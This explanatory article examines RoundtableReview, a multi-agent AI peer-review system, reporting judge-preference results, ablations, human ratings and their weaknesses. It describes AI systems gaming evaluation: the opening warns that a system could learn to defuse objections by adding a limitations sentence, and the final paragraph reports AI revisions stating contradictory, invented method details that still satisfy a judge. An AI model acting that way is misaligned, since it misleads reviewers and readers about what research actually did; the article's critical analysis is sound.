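One rule bars reviewers from listing a weakness that the authors already admit in the section on limitations or future work, so the paper itself can answer some objections, much as a rebuttal would. This spares authors from criticism for being honest, but in a longer loop a system could learn to neutralise serious objections by adding a sentence that admits them.

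The developers tested RoundtableReview on material for 40 papers, using ARIS and another system, PaperOrchestra, to write the drafts. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max compared each draft with its revision. The table shows the range of results from the three judges.

| How the system produced the review | Revision preferred, ARIS | Revision preferred, PaperOrchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Full RoundtableReview | 92.5–97.5% | 87.5–90.0% |
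| Without deliberation | 90.0–95.0% | 82.5–85.0% |
| With equal voting weights | 95.0–100% | 52.5–55.0% |

Deliberation made little difference, adding between zero and three preferred revisions out of 40 for any one judge and writing system. The effect of the voting weights appears much larger for PaperOrchestra, but the weights are very unlikely to have caused it directly. With the published values, a weighted vote differs from a simple majority only in a few rare splits, such as when the two heaviest voters oppose the other three over a comment by the cross-domain researcher. The weights also influence how the chair ranks the comments, but chance differences between runs could matter just as much. Without a repeat run of the full system, a gain of three papers is weak evidence for deliberation.

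A single review by GLM-5.2 also did well against RoundtableReview. When the judges directly compared the revised versions of papers written by ARIS, two of the three preferred those based on the single review, and the third was evenly split. For papers written by PaperOrchestra, two of the three preferred the versions based on RoundtableReview. The single review contained about four times as many comments as RoundtableReview's, so RoundtableReview may still save authors time.

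One PhD researcher and two graduate students also compared revised versions of six of the 40 papers. With ARIS, they preferred RoundtableReview's version to the single review's in 77.8% of their judgements, the opposite of what the model judges had found. But they agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.087. They compared revisions only with other revisions, so the finding that revision improved the original drafts depends entirely on automatic judges.

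An example in *Discuss More, Comment Less* shows how a revision can satisfy a judge without improving the research. The draft describes adding realistic errors to medical data by replacing each correct answer with a similar one. Reviews from The AI Scientist and RoundtableReview both called for more detail. The paper revised after The AI Scientist's review states that the procedure requires a similarity above 0.6 and picks at random from the five closest answers. The paper revised after RoundtableReview's review states that there is no similarity threshold and that the procedure always takes the closest answer. Both revisions describe the same experiment, so at least one is wrong, but a judge who reads only the paper would find either more complete than the draft.
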